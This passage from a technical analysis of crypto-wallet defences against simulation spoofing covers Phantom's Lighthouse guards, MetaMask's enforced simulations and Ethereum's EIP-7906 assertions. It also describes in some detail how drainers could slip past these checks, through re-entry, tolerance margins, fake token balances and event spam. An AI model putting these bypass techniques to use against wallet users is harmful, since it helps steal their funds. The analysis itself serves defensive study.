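The description also doesn't guarantee the outcome, because it isn't part of what Alice signs, and the blockchain enforces only the signed fields and the contract's code. A paper by You et al. gives the example of a type of USDC signature that authorises one payment. The wallet can display the merchant, the amount and the time limit, and the token contract enforces all three. The contract doesn't enforce which order the payment is for, so someone could present the same payment for another order at the same price.

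They tested two designs that also enforce the order and let only a chosen payment company submit the signature, without leaving an allowance. Both send the money through an intermediary contract, which then pays the merchant. The signed recipient is therefore the intermediary, so a wallet that displays only the signed fields doesn't show Alice the merchant's address.

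## Phantom's on-chain checks on Solana

An ordinary transaction preview doesn't control what the transaction does on the blockchain. The Solana wallet Phantom tries to fix this by adding instructions to the transaction before the user signs it. These instructions compare the actual result with the preview and cancel the whole transaction if the two differ.

Phantom already scanned transactions for signs of fraud using scans supplied by Blowfish, which Phantom compared to a firewall. The scans flagged blacklisted programs, suspicious SetAuthority calls, leftover approvals and attempts to detect the simulation. Such a scan has to detect the trick before the user signs, which is hard with a drainer like Aqua, whose program pays out in the simulation. The new check runs after the drainer's program, so it only has to detect that money is missing.

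Phantom calls the added instructions Guard Instructions. They invoke Lighthouse, an open-source Solana program for on-chain assertions, which are checks that run with the transaction and revert it if the outcome breaks a stated condition.

### From preview to guard

Suppose Alice has 50 SOL and a website offers her a free membership badge. The program behind the offer is a drainer whose stored bit is 0, so it does nothing harmful yet.

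1. **Simulate.** Phantom runs the proposed transaction. Alice's balance stays the same, apart from the fee.
2. **Derive conditions.** Phantom turns this result into a rule, such as "at the end, Alice's account must hold at least 50 SOL minus the fee".
3. **Append the assertion.** Phantom adds an instruction after the dapp's last one. It calls Lighthouse with Alice's account and the rule.
4. **Sign.** Alice signs the longer transaction. The website can't remove the guard without making her signature invalid.
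5. **Execute.** The thief flips the bit and submits the transaction. Validators run its instructions in order, and the drainer's program takes Alice's SOL.
6. **Check.** Lighthouse reads the balance that the drainer's program has left and compares it with the rule.
7. **Commit or revert.** If the rule holds, the changes become permanent. Here it doesn't, so Lighthouse returns an error and the SOL goes back to Alice.

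This works because, as Solana's *Transactions* explains, one failed instruction cancels everything in the transaction except the fee. The thief can't spend the SOL between steps 5 and 7, because Solana locks the accounts that a running transaction may change. The wallet can also add instructions without the dapp's help. An ordinary Ethereum transaction makes a single call, with no list of instructions to add to, so MetaMask had to find another way to do this.

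The wallet derives a set of conditions C from the preview f(T, S0, E0), and Alice signs T and C together. The blockchain then computes f(T, S1, E1) and keeps the result only if it satisfies C. The same check applies whether the thief changed the contract while Alice was reading or after she signed, or whether the program used a red pill. Lighthouse, which the thief doesn't control, enforces C, whereas the exchange's own code enforced Alice's minimum in her earlier swap.

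### A drainer that takes 10 SOL

*Protect Solana Transactions with Lighthouse Assertion Guards*, a guide from the blockchain node company QuickNode, tests such a guard with a short script on a Solana test network. The script runs two instructions, each with and without the guard. The harmless one writes a memo to the log, and the malicious one transfers the user's SOL to a thief. The guard requires the final balance to be at least the starting balance minus 5,000 lamports, the base fee for one signature. A lamport is a billionth of a SOL, so Alice's minimum is 49.999995 SOL.

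QuickNode's drainer takes everything. If it took only 10 of Alice's 50 SOL, the four runs would go as follows, each starting from 50 SOL:

| Instruction | Guard | Balance before the check | Result | Alice's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | Yes | 49.999995 SOL | Commits | 49.999995 SOL |
| Memo | No | no check | Commits | 49.999995 SOL |
| Drainer | Yes | 39.999995 SOL | Reverts | 49.999995 SOL |
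| Drainer | No | no check | Commits | 39.999995 SOL |

The guard reduces Alice's loss from 10 SOL to the 0.000005 SOL fee. In QuickNode's output, too, only the unguarded drainer succeeds.

The script tests the guard but doesn't reproduce a false preview. Its drainer makes a plain transfer, which any correct simulation would have exposed, and the script bases the guard's limit on the starting balance instead of a simulation. The condition is also too strict for many real transactions, which pay a priority fee so that validators will include them sooner. If Alice paid a priority fee of 10,000 lamports, she would have 49.999985 SOL after the harmless memo, and the guard would cancel the transaction.

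### What an assertion can check

Lighthouse's *Overview* lists general assertions about any account and specialised ones for common types, such as token accounts. These are the most useful for a wallet:

| What the assertion checks | Example of a condition | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| SOL balance | At least 49.999995 SOL remains | A drainer taking SOL |
| Account owner | The system program still owns the account | Assign giving the account to a thief's program |
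| Token account | 5,000 USDC, same owner, no approved spender | A token transfer, SetAuthority or a hidden approval |
| Stored data | An exchange's price is within a given range | A trade at a manipulated price |
| Change between two points | The balance falls by no more than the preview showed | Theft of money that arrived after the preview |

A balance check alone doesn't prevent theft after the transaction. In an example from Lighthouse, a transaction should reduce a token balance from 100 to 90. The wallet requires the final balance to be 90 and the account to have no delegate, Solana's term for an approved spender. Without the second condition, a drainer could leave the 90 tokens in place, make itself the delegate and take them later.

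A fixed number can also go out of date. Suppose Alice's transaction uses a durable nonce, so it never expires, and the guard requires at least 49.999995 SOL. A year later she has 500 SOL. The thief flips the bit and takes 450, and the guard lets the transaction through because 50 remain. Requiring exactly 49.999995 SOL wouldn't help, since the thief can read that number in the signed transaction and leave that much.

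Comparing Alice's balance at two points within the transaction solves this. One Lighthouse instruction runs first and copies her current balance into a memory account, a small account for storing such values. Another runs last and compares the copy with what she has left. The comparison would show a loss of 450 SOL, whatever she owned on the day of the preview. This method requires an extra instruction and an extra account. Phantom has not published which kind of condition it uses.

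Lighthouse checks only the effects for which the wallet adds a condition. A Solana transaction must list every account it may change, so the wallet can set conditions for each listed account that belongs to the user. But these conditions check only whether the result matches the preview, not whether the transaction is safe. If the preview shows 10 SOL going to a stranger and Alice confirms, Lighthouse allows the payment.

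### Good transactions that fail

Phantom warns developers that assertions can cause a transaction to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded, such as a swap in which the final token balance differs from the one in the assertion. If Alice made her swap on Solana and another trade slightly lowered her proceeds, an assertion that required exactly the previewed amount would cancel the swap, even if she would still have received more than her minimum.

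The wallet therefore needs some tolerance. Berger writes in *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol* that the guards act on a "material discrepancy", but gives no threshold. A thief can take any amount within the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1 per cent on Alice's 50 SOL would let a drainer keep half a SOL.

A guard could reasonably be stricter about what leaves the account than about what arrives, since the amount a user sells is usually fixed. It would still need to check what arrives to catch an attack like the one Zengo demonstrated, in which the contract kept the user's payment and sent nothing back.

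Guards can also be unfair to an honest dapp. Lighthouse describes a game in which players pay 1,000 BONK, a Solana token, for a chance at a jackpot. A player who adds the condition "I have won" can keep trying for little more than the fees, because each losing attempt reverts and returns the stake. A wallet could do this by accident if its preview of a raffle showed Alice winning and it enforced that result. She would then pay for her ticket only if she won.

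### Space, computation and altered transactions

The Lighthouse program's address alone takes 32 bytes of a transaction, which can't exceed 1,232 bytes in Solana's older formats. Solana Foundation's *Larger Transaction Sizes* (2026) reports that the limit rose to 4,096 bytes on 15 September 2026, but only for a new format called v1, which wallets have to support separately. Ledger's hardware wallets can't yet sign v1 transactions, according to Phantom's *Domain and transaction warnings*. Lighthouse saves some space by combining several conditions on an account into one instruction.

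The checks also use computation. QuickNode says the amount is relatively small but can raise the priority fee and make validators less likely to include the transaction.

More awkwardly, the blockchain records a different transaction from the one the dapp built. This matters for x402, a protocol for paying for web services. On Solana, a server called a facilitator pays the fee for each x402 payment, so it inspects the instructions before signing. Coinbase's *SVM Mechanisms* (2026), the documentation for one version of the code, notes that Phantom adds one Lighthouse instruction to these payments and that Solflare, another Solana wallet, adds two. The developers had to allow these as optional instructions. The code's default computation limit is 20,000 units, and the payment, a memo and the budget settings use about 15,000, which leaves about 5,000 for the Lighthouse instructions.

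x402's *Exact* now also lists Lighthouse among the programs that a facilitator may accept after simulating a payment. Smaller dapps may have nobody watching for such changes. If their servers accept only a fixed number of instructions, they will reject guarded transactions until a developer updates them.

### When someone else has already signed

Every signer on Solana signs the whole transaction, so if a dapp has collected another signature before asking Alice for hers, Phantom can't add a guard without invalidating that signature.

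Honest developers have used this rule to stop wallets from changing their transactions. In 2023, before Phantom announced its guards, a developer complained in *How to disable Priority Fee's instructions when signing with Phantom?* that Phantom had broken a dapp by adding two fee instructions. The dapp's other signers checked the number of instructions and rejected the altered transaction. The recommended fix was for the dapp to sign first, because Phantom did not change partly signed transactions. A drainer can also sign first, using a key the thief creates for the purpose.

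When Phantom can't safely predict a transaction's outcome, it warns the user that the dapp could be malicious. It advises developers to avoid this warning by using one signer, or by having Phantom sign first and then collecting the other signatures on the transaction it returns. It also advises splitting transactions that are close to the size limit. Phantom doesn't mention guards in this advice, but following it would give the wallet the freedom and space to add them.

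This seems a reasonable default, though it can cause problems for honest dapps. A split transaction no longer executes all-or-nothing, so the first half may go through and the second fail. A dapp that has another signer must also accept the altered version, because the network will reject the transaction if the dapp attaches Alice's signature to the original copy.

Lighthouse proposes another way to handle a drainer transaction that the thief has already signed. Jito, a company whose software many Solana validators run, lets users submit a bundle of transactions that execute in order and succeed or fail together. The wallet leaves the drainer's transaction unchanged and follows it with a second transaction that contains only the assertion. If the assertion fails, the drainer's transaction fails too.

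The bundle protects Alice only if the thief can't submit the first transaction alone. A website using Aqua or Vanish submitted the transaction itself, so it could have ignored the bundle. The wallet would have to withhold the signed transaction from the website and submit the bundle itself. Even then, anyone who obtained the drainer's transaction from a failed bundle could submit it separately until it expired.

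### The audit and the missing measurements

Berger writes that the guards ensure users can trust the previews, and that Phantom was the first wallet to take such measures against simulation spoofing. The Solana Foundation supported Lighthouse with a grant, and OtterSec, the company that had warned about durable nonces, audited the program. The announcement is undated, but Coinbase's code shows that Phantom was adding guards to transactions on the main network by April 2026.

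An older description of Lighthouse calls the program experimental and unaudited. It gives a program address beginning with L1, while the address in Coinbase's code begins with L2, so the audit presumably covers a later release. Users also need to know who can change the program after an audit, because anyone able to replace its code could make every assertion pass. The older description listed non-upgradeable releases as "coming soon".

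An audit of Lighthouse can establish that it evaluates conditions correctly, but Phantom's software determines which conditions to add, how much tolerance to allow and when to leave the guard out. A mistake in those choices would let a theft through even if Lighthouse had no flaws.

Berger gives no figures for thefts prevented or legitimate transactions cancelled, and nobody appears to have measured either independently. A researcher could do part of this by counting failed assertions and checking which ones involved known drainers, since these failures return a recognisable error and Solana records failed transactions that reach a block. But this would undercount prevented thefts, because a thief who receives the signed transaction can see the guard in it and may decide not to submit it, leaving no record.

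Successful thefts could provide better evidence. A researcher could measure what share of the transactions in which known drainers emptied an account contained a Lighthouse instruction, then compare it with the share among ordinary dapp transactions from the same months. If the guards work, the share should be much lower among the thefts.

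## MetaMask's enforced simulations

MetaMask tries to do for Ethereum-style networks what Phantom does for Solana. It turns the preview into conditions, and the blockchain cancels the transaction if the outcome doesn't meet them. MetaMask calls this an enforced simulation and labels it "Added protection" on the confirmation screen. The feature works only for smart accounts.

### Why an ordinary account can't check its own transaction

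An ordinary Ethereum transaction makes a single call, so it can't include a check after that call. Alice's wallet could check her balance in a second transaction, but a failed check would revert only that transaction, because the first would already be final.

The wallet could instead call a checking contract, which would call the dapp's contract and then compare balances. But an Ethereum contract can read its caller's address, which here would be the checking contract's instead of Alice's. In her swap, the exchange would try to take the 3,000 USDC from the checking contract, which has none.

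A smart account avoids this problem because EIP-7702 lets Alice attach code to her existing address. The code can record her balances, make the dapp's call and compare the balances afterwards, all in one transaction. The call to the exchange still comes from Alice's address. Consensys, which develops MetaMask, says such accounts can "encode custom validation logic".

Phantom can't add a guard if a website has already collected another signature. MetaMask doesn't have this problem with an ordinary dapp request, because the transaction needs only Alice's signature.

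### What "Added protection" does for the user

In November 2026, according to MetaMask's help page, the browser extension enabled enforced simulations by default when a smart account dealt with a contract that MetaMask didn't trust. The feature was available on 15 networks, including Ethereum, Polygon, Base and Arbitrum. New users get a smart account automatically, but all users can switch it on or off for each network, so someone could have the protection on Ethereum but not on Polygon.

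The help page doesn't explain how MetaMask decides which contracts to trust. It advises users to tick the "Added protection" box for unfamiliar dapps, complex transactions and large sums, so the box probably isn't ticked by default in all of these cases. A user about to send a large sum to a well-known contract should make sure the box is ticked.

The protection raises the network fee because the checks use gas, but MetaMask takes no share of it. If the outcome doesn't match the simulation, the transaction reverts and the user loses only the fee. Suppose a protected transaction uses 300,000 gas at a price of 2 billionths of an ETH per unit. A mismatch would cost Alice 0.0006 ETH, or about $2 at the ETH price on the day of the 143.45 ETH theft. That is twenty times what Zengo's demonstration contract took, but very little compared with losing the contents of a wallet.

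### Recording a balance and comparing it

The feature appears to use MetaMask's Delegation Framework, a set of contracts that lets an account give someone permission to act for it within limits, called caveats. MetaMask calls this permission a delegation, but it is separate from an EIP-7702 delegation, which attaches code to an account. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* explains that each caveat has an enforcer, a contract that can check conditions before and after the permitted call. If a condition fails, the enforcer reverts the whole transaction.

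MetaMask's release notes for version 13.1.0 of the extension, which mention a setting for the tolerance "applied to delegation caveats when enforced simulations is enabled", confirm the use of caveats. The *Changelog* for MetaMask's transaction software adds indirect evidence. According to it, developers can now insert their own code after a simulation and before signing, when the wallet would need to derive the conditions and add them to the transaction.

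None of these documents names the enforcers that the feature uses, so their identity remains unconfirmed. The most likely candidates are the balance-change enforcers in *Caveats Enforcers*, a guide published with the framework's code. They cover a network's own currency, ERC-20 tokens and two kinds of NFT standard, ERC-721 and ERC-1155. The help page lists the same three token standards for previews. If MetaMask uses these enforcers, a protected transaction would work like this:

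1. **Set the limits.** The wallet simulates the dapp's call and writes a caveat for each balance change.
2. **Sign.** Alice signs a transaction that calls the framework's central contract, the DelegationManager, instead of calling the dapp's contract directly.
3. **Record.** Each enforcer locks the permission, so that nothing else can use it at the same time, and stores Alice's current balance.
4. **Call.** Alice's account makes the dapp's call.
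5. **Compare.** Each enforcer removes the lock, reads the balance again and compares the change with its limit.
6. **Commit or revert.** The changes become permanent only if every enforcer accepts the result.

If B0 is the balance before the call and B1 the balance after it, an enforcer can check one of two conditions:

maximum decrease: B0 − B1 ≤ D

minimum increase: B1 − B0 ≥ G

Alice may lose at most D of an asset and must gain at least G. Like Lighthouse's comparison of two points, these limits protect money that arrived after the preview. The early ERC-1155 caveat could only require an increase, but MetaMask later added limits on decreases.

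Balance limits alone would leave the permission too broad. If someone else could use it, they could make Alice's account approve a thief as a spender, because an approval doesn't change any balance. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists other caveats that restrict which contract the account may call and with what input data. The wallet could also let only Alice use the permission.

These restrictions would matter most after a mismatch. The reverted transaction and any signed permission inside it are public, and the revert erases any record that the permission was used. A caveat limiting the permission to certain blocks could make it expire. MetaMask's help page doesn't specify which of these restrictions the feature applies.

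### The 0.1 MATIC fraud

In Zengo's demonstration, the wallet's preview showed −0.1 MATIC and +0.016 WETH, but the contract kept the MATIC and sent nothing back. Suppose Alice has 20 MATIC and 0.2 WETH, and her wallet falls for the same red pill. With no tolerance, the enforcers would find this after the call:

| Asset | B0 | B1 | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATIC | 20 | 19.9 | Falls by at most 0.1 | Passes |
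| WETH | 0.2 | 0.2 | Rises by at least 0.016 | Fails |

The WETH enforcer reverts the transaction, and Alice gets her 0.1 MATIC back. (The table ignores the fee, which the network deducts before the code runs.)

A limit on losses alone would not have stopped this fraud, because the contract took exactly the amount shown in the preview. The enforcers must also check that the promised payment arrives. The thief could get the transaction accepted by paying the 0.016 WETH, but would lose about $30 to gain ten cents.

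As with Phantom's guards, the result would be the same if, instead of using a red pill, the thief had changed the contract's data after Alice signed.

### How much price movement is acceptable

Like Phantom's guards, these conditions need some tolerance for honest price changes. The release notes show that the tolerance is configurable but give no default. If the wallet applies a tolerance s as a percentage of each previewed change, the limits become:

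maximum decrease = previewed decrease × (1 + s)

minimum increase = previewed increase × (1 − s)

In Alice's swap, the preview showed 0.9901 WETH, her own minimum was 0.98, and another trader's purchase reduced her proceeds to 0.9842. The tolerance determines whether her wallet would allow this:

| Tolerance | Minimum WETH | Result at 0.9842 WETH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9901 | Reverts |
| 0.5% | 0.9851 | Reverts |
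| 2% | 0.9703 | Goes through |

With a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, the wallet would cancel a trade that Alice had agreed to accept. A 2 per cent tolerance would let a malicious exchange that ignored her minimum keep 0.0198 WETH, worth about $60 at the pool's price. The release notes list the same percentages as defaults for MetaMask's own swap feature, with 0.5 per cent for pairs of stablecoins and 2 per cent for most other Ethereum-style trades. That is a separate setting, so its defaults don't establish the tolerance for enforced simulations.

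When a transaction sends money out and brings it back, the effect of a percentage tolerance depends on whether the wallet applies it to the net change or to the full payment. The victim of the 143.45 ETH theft probably saw only the net change, a tiny gain because the refund was slightly larger than the payment. A 2 per cent tolerance on that gain would be practically zero, and the theft would fail. If the wallet applied it to the full payment, the thief could keep almost 2.9 ETH. Using the net change is safer, but it could cancel an honest transaction that moves large sums in both directions and leaves a small, slightly unpredictable difference.

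### Outcomes that differ from the preview but pass

MetaMask claims that the preview is "guaranteed to match what happens onchain". That claim is too strong, even without any tolerance, because the balance-change enforcers check only that gains don't fall below a minimum and losses don't exceed a maximum. A user could receive more than the preview showed, which they won't mind, but some worse outcomes could also pass these checks.

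The ERC-721 enforcer, for example, appears to check how many NFTs Alice owns in a collection, not which ones. Suppose a website offers a rare NFT for 10 ETH. The contract delivers it in the simulation, but on the blockchain it delivers a common one from the same collection. Alice pays the expected 10 ETH and her count rises by one, so both conditions hold. To catch this, the wallet would also need to check that she owns the specific NFT shown in the preview.

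A second problem is that the enforcer reads Alice's balance from the token's own contract. The genuine WETH contract returns the correct balance, but a thief who wrote the token's contract can make it return any number. The preview might show Alice receiving 5,000 units of a new token, and the contract could then return a balance that includes them even if they never arrived. Even if the units really existed, they could be worthless, because the enforcer checks the quantity of a token but not its value.

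The framework's developers are more careful than the help page, warning that enforcers do not guarantee the final state after a permission has been used. In one of their examples, an enforcer confirms that Bob's balance rose, then another collects a payment from Bob, which can reduce the balance again. A simple transaction with only balance checks would avoid this conflict, but it would still not be protected against anything that happens after the last check.

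### Approvals, new account code and offline signatures

Enforced simulations add little protection against approval phishing. An approval doesn't change any balances, so it would satisfy every balance condition, and the later theft would happen in a separate transaction without any enforcers.

An enforcer could compare the allowance before and after the call, but this wouldn't help if the preview already showed an unlimited approval. The framework's enforcer for approvals instead lets Alice give someone permission only to cancel her existing approvals. A service could use this to cancel them after a theft or a security incident, if it acted before the thief did.

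Changes to the account's own code are even harder to guard against. Because an EIP-7702 authorisation stays in effect even if the transaction reverts, an enforcer that detected the change could cancel the dapp's call but couldn't restore the old code. The wallet has to reject a malicious authorisation before Alice signs it.

Offline signatures such as permits also bypass the check, because the thief's own transaction contains none of Alice's conditions. MetaMask's help page describes simulation only for contract calls and doesn't discuss approvals, code changes or offline signatures.

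### If the simulation server is wrong

A false result from MetaMask's simulation server can still mislead Alice, but enforcement limits the damage in some cases. If an attacker takes over the server and makes it report that the fraudulent contract will pay 0.016 WETH, the wallet makes that payment a condition of the transaction, and the blockchain cancels the transaction when no WETH arrives. Enforcement could also stop some of the thefts that Beosin described, in which attackers control the nodes that supply a wallet's data.

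The attacker could do better by omitting a loss from the preview. Suppose the transaction sends 5,000 USDC to the thief, but the server reports no balance changes. If the wallet sets limits only for assets in the preview, it will set none for USDC and the transfer will go through. The wallet could prevent this by limiting the loss of every valuable token Alice owns, though each extra check would use more gas. It could also read the transaction itself, since a plain USDC transfer contains the recipient and the amount.

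An honest server can also make mistakes. If it overstated the proceeds of every swap, users would repeatedly pay for reverted transactions. If it returned no result, the wallet would have no figures to derive conditions from. MetaMask's help page doesn't cover this case, but it warns that users who turn off "Basic Functionality", which allows the wallet to use the server, also lose Added protection.

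The wallet must also base its conditions on the preview that Alice actually saw. MetaMask's transaction software can repeat a simulation every three seconds while a request is active. Suppose the thief changes the contract just before she clicks, and a new simulation shows a loss of 143.45 ETH instead of a tiny gain. If the wallet silently updated its conditions to match the new simulation, it would permit the theft. It should either keep the old conditions or show her the new result and ask again.

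### One payment can satisfy two checks

A balance check measures how much arrived, but not where it came from. Suppose a lending service owes Alice 0.016 WETH and lets anyone trigger the payment to her address. A malicious contract could offer her 0.016 WETH for her MATIC, keep the MATIC and trigger the payment from the lending service. Her WETH balance would rise by the promised amount, so the check would pass, even though she was already owed that WETH. This would be hard to do on a large scale because the thief would need to find victims with suitable payments waiting.

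Another weakness involves re-entry, when a contract starts a new call into a system before an earlier one has finished. Suppose Alice has no USDC and gives a trader two permissions. Each lets the trader take 1 ETH if her USDC balance rises by at least 3,000.

1. The trader uses the first permission. Its enforcer records 0 USDC, and Alice's account sends 1 ETH to the trader's contract.
2. Before paying, the contract uses the second permission. Its enforcer also records 0 USDC, and Alice's account sends another 1 ETH.
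3. The contract pays Alice 3,000 USDC.
4. Both enforcers find that her balance has risen by 3,000 USDC, so both checks pass.

Alice has sold 2 ETH but been paid for only 1. The lock would not prevent this, because each permission has its own lock. The framework also allows one permission to run inside another, at least when its payment enforcer collects money.

*Caveats Enforcers* warns of a related problem in which Alice gives Bob a permission and Bob passes it on to Charlie with a further condition. Both conditions apply to the same call, so a single payment can satisfy both. The developers offer another set of enforcers that add the required increases together. In their example, three conditions require increases of 1,000, 200 and 300 tokens, so the balance must rise by 1,500. This prevents double counting, but the total would be too high if the 200 and 300 were meant to be part of the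 1,000. These enforcers also can't limit losses.

The two-permission attack should be less of a concern for Added protection if, for each transaction, the wallet creates a single-use permission that only Alice can use. The thief would then need another still-valid permission from her.

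## Ethereum's proposal to check a transaction's outcome

MetaMask's enforced simulations can compare only the balances that the wallet selected before the user signed. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to Ethereum that would remove this limit. It would add a read-only step at the end of a transaction, with access to every event and nearly every net change to balances, stored data, contract code and nonces. If the result broke a condition that the user signed, Ethereum would cancel the transaction's main work but still charge the fee.

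The draft dates from February 2025, and its design has changed a great deal since. In the original design, a transaction would have carried a fixed list of restrictions, such as "writes to these three storage slots and nothing else". Now it can call a program that examines the outcome. Revisions in 2026 also renamed the final step from POST_TX to ASSERT and dropped an instruction called TXDIFF, so descriptions written a few months earlier are out of date.

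### A transaction made of frames

An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no room for a check after its single call, so EIP-7906 depends on a second draft. *EIP-8141* (Buterin, lightclient and colleagues, 2026) proposes a frame transaction, a list of up to 64 calls, known as frames, that run in order. Its main purpose is to let an account choose its own signature method and let someone else pay its fee, but a later frame can also hold the check.

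Suppose a website asks Alice to send 10 ETH to a contract. In the simulation the contract returns 9.9 ETH and keeps 0.1 ETH as a deposit. As a frame transaction, this would run as follows:

1. **Approve.** A VERIFY frame checks Alice's signature and approves payment of the fee. Ethereum immediately collects the most that the transaction could cost.
2. **Act.** A SENDER frame calls the website's contract from Alice's address, with the 10 ETH.
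3. **Check.** An ASSERT frame, the kind that EIP-7906 adds, calls a contract that compares the outcome with Alice's conditions. If they don't hold, Ethereum cancels step 2.
4. **Settle.** Ethereum refunds the part of the fee that the transaction didn't use.

Alice wouldn't have to turn her account into a smart account first, which MetaMask's feature requires, because Ethereum would supply default code for accounts that have none.

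### One assertion, worked through

The contract in the ASSERT frame reads the outcome with an instruction called TXTRACE. Each use returns one value from one of five tables:

| Table | What an entry contains |
|---|---|
| Balances | An address and its ETH before and after |
| Storage | A contract's address, a slot, and the slot's value before and after |
| Code | An address and a fingerprint of its code before and after |
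| Nonces | An address and its nonce before and after |
| Events | The contract that wrote the event, and the event's searchable fields |

"Before" means the start of the transaction, and "after" means the moment of the check. A slot that goes from 5 to 9 and back to 5 doesn't appear. A second instruction, EVENTDATACOPY, copies the rest of an event's data.

Alice's condition might be "I lose at most 0.1 ETH plus the fee, and my account's code does not change":

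```
loss = my balance before − my balance after
if I am the gas payer: loss = loss − gas_pre_charge
if loss > 0.1 ETH: revert
if my address is in the code table: revert
```

The second line is necessary because Ethereum has already taken the fee from Alice's balance when the check runs. TXTRACE returns both the amount collected and the address that paid it. If Alice starts with 20 ETH and Ethereum collects 0.003 ETH, the two possible outcomes are:

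| | Contract returns 9.9 ETH | Contract keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Balance before | 20 | 20 |
| Balance after | 19.897 | 9.997 |
| Difference | 0.103 | 10.003 |
| Minus the fee collected | 0.1 | 10 |
| Result | Passes | Fails, and the 10 ETH returns to Alice |

The theft of the 143.45 ETH probably worked like the second outcome. If the transaction costs only 0.002 ETH, Alice gets the other 0.001 ETH back after the check. If a sponsor pays the fee, the assertion must skip the subtraction, or a thief could take an extra 0.003 ETH without breaking the condition.

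The check uses little gas. This transaction changes two balances and no code, so the check needs at most eight TXTRACE calls at 100 gas each. The extra frame adds 475 gas, and Alice also pays for the gas used to load and run the rest of the assertion's code.

The code condition covers only changes that happen while the transaction runs. Forshtat and colleagues give the example of SETDELEGATE, a proposed instruction that could replace an account's delegation. The condition wouldn't stop a thief who had phished an EIP-7702 authorisation from Alice. A frame transaction has no field for such an authorisation, so the thief would submit it in another transaction, where her assertion doesn't run.

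### Why the check comes last

A call that runs after the check has passed could still take the money, and MetaMask's enforcers can have this weakness. Under EIP-7906, only further ASSERT frames may follow an ASSERT frame. A wallet and a security company could each add one, and either frame could cancel the transaction. Neither frame could affect the other's check, because ASSERT frames can't write anything.

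Putting the check last also stops contracts from using the new instructions to exploit each other's stored data. TXTRACE can read data that a contract doesn't otherwise make available to other contracts, and a trading contract could take advantage of that data if it could read it halfway through a transaction. By the time an ASSERT frame runs, it's too late to act on the data.

In the forum thread *EIP-7906*, the reviewer jochem-brouwer argued against a special frame because EIP-8141 already lets a group of frames succeed or fail together, so an ordinary frame at the end of the group could do the check. Forshtat replied that a failed check would then cancel only that group, and users would need to know which parts of the transaction it covered. A rule that covers all of the dapp's calls seems better for a wallet, since few users would check where a group ends.

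The reviewer also worried that recording the "before" values would slow some Ethereum software down. Forshtat thinks the extra work would be small. The price of a storage write already depends on the slot's original value, and the software must be able to undo any transaction anyway.

### Why a failed check still costs money

By the time an assertion fails, the builder has already executed the dapp's calls. If Ethereum dropped the transaction without charging for it, an attacker could fill blocks with heavy computation, deliberately fail their own check and pay nothing. The transaction therefore stays in the block, and Ethereum charges the payer for the gas used up to the failure. Alice gets her 10 ETH back but loses up to 0.003 ETH.

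The validation prefix, which is everything up to the payment approval, also remains in effect. An assertion can detect a harmful change there but can't undo it, so the wallet has to put all of the dapp's calls after the approval.

Sponsors, who pay other users' fees, have a harder problem. Suppose a sponsor pays Alice's 0.003 ETH fee, and a later frame repays it with 9 USDC. If Alice adds an assertion that fails, Ethereum cancels the repayment but keeps the sponsor's ETH. Alice gains nothing but also pays nothing, so an attacker could repeat this until the sponsor ran out of money. Simulating the transaction first wouldn't protect the sponsor, because the assertion can depend on stored data that the attacker changes after the sponsor agrees to pay, a trick drainers also use against wallet users.

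The sponsor could require repayment before approving the fee. But a commenter in the thread points out that the public mempool would reject the transaction, because its rules don't allow a token transfer in the validation prefix. These sponsored transactions would have to use private channels, and would lose a planned protection against censorship that covers only the public mempool. The commenter proposed exempting the repayment from cancellation, but the current draft has no such exemption.

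### What a balance check misses

Earlier in the thread *EIP-7906*, a developer who works with Safe, the shared wallet system that Bybit used, wrote that Safe can compare an account before and after a transaction, but only for the assets, approvals and settings that somebody has listed. The developer added that the successful attacks tend to be "the ones nobody thought to put on the list".

Suppose Alice once gave a contract an unlimited approval for a token she has since forgotten. The contract uses a red pill so that it takes the token on the blockchain but not in the simulation. If her wallet sets limits only for assets in the preview, it has no limit for this one. An assertion under EIP-7906 wouldn't need to know beforehand which token to look for, because it could check every Transfer event that names Alice as the sender and reject any she hadn't agreed to.

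| Change | Balance check on listed assets | EIP-7906 assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a listed token | Caught | Caught |
| Loss of an unlisted token | Missed | Caught, from Transfer events |
| New approval by the user | Missed | Caught, from Approval events |
| A different NFT from the same collection | Missed | Caught, because the event identifies the NFT |
| New rules for a shared wallet | Missed | Caught, from the storage table |
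| Later theft with an old approval or permit | Missed | Missed |

The last column assumes that someone has written an assertion that looks for the change. In the Bybit theft, the condition "slot 0 of our wallet does not change" would have cancelled the malicious transaction, but the thieves submitted that transaction themselves and would have left the condition out. To prevent this, the shared wallet's code would have to refuse any transaction without the required ASSERT frame and provide no other way to execute transactions that skipped this rule. The contract that does the check must also be impossible to upgrade, or the transaction could replace its code before the check ran.

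The storage table can miss changes in the rare cases where Ethereum wipes all of an account's stored data at once, for example when it removes an otherwise empty account. The table then omits any slots that the transaction didn't write to individually, because listing them could take an unlimited amount of work. Even a perfectly written assertion therefore can't provide the "bulletproof guarantee" against unintended consequences that Forshtat promised in the thread.

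### Writing an assertion that works

Alice's two conditions limit only her ETH, so a thief could still take all of her USDC. Forshtat and colleagues regard the false sense of security that such gaps create as the main risk, and they consider an incomplete assertion no better than none.

It isn't settled who should write the conditions. A dapp's developers know best what their contracts should do, but a malicious dapp would supply conditions that permit the theft. One developer has built a demonstration on a test network, where any wallet could call reusable assertion contracts for each token standard. This looks like the most practical start, since a few well-reviewed contracts could cover transfers and approvals while the wallet filled in the amounts.

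Some legitimate transactions are hard to describe in advance. An exchange that searches several pools for the best price may choose different pools after Alice signs. A rule listing the storage slots the trade could change would then cancel it, so a rule limiting what she pays and receives is safer. Forshtat acknowledges that a rule forbidding all other changes wouldn't work for such trades.

An assertion that gets a price from another contract can also be unreliable, because the transaction may already have moved that price. The other contract can also detect that an assertion is calling it by trying TXTRACE, which fails outside assertions, and then return a false value, much like a contract with a red pill. Forshtat and colleagues advise comparing the outcome with amounts fixed at signing or with "before" values. The transaction can't alter either, though an earlier transaction in the same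 block can still affect the "before" values.

A malicious contract could also write thousands of worthless events to make the check more expensive. The other tables are sorted by address, so an assertion can find Alice's entries quickly, but it has to read the events one by one. Reading a single field from 10,000 events would use 1 million gas. If the ASSERT frame runs out of gas, Ethereum treats the check as failed and Alice loses only the fee. She is in danger if the assertion instead stops halfway through the events and approves the transaction.

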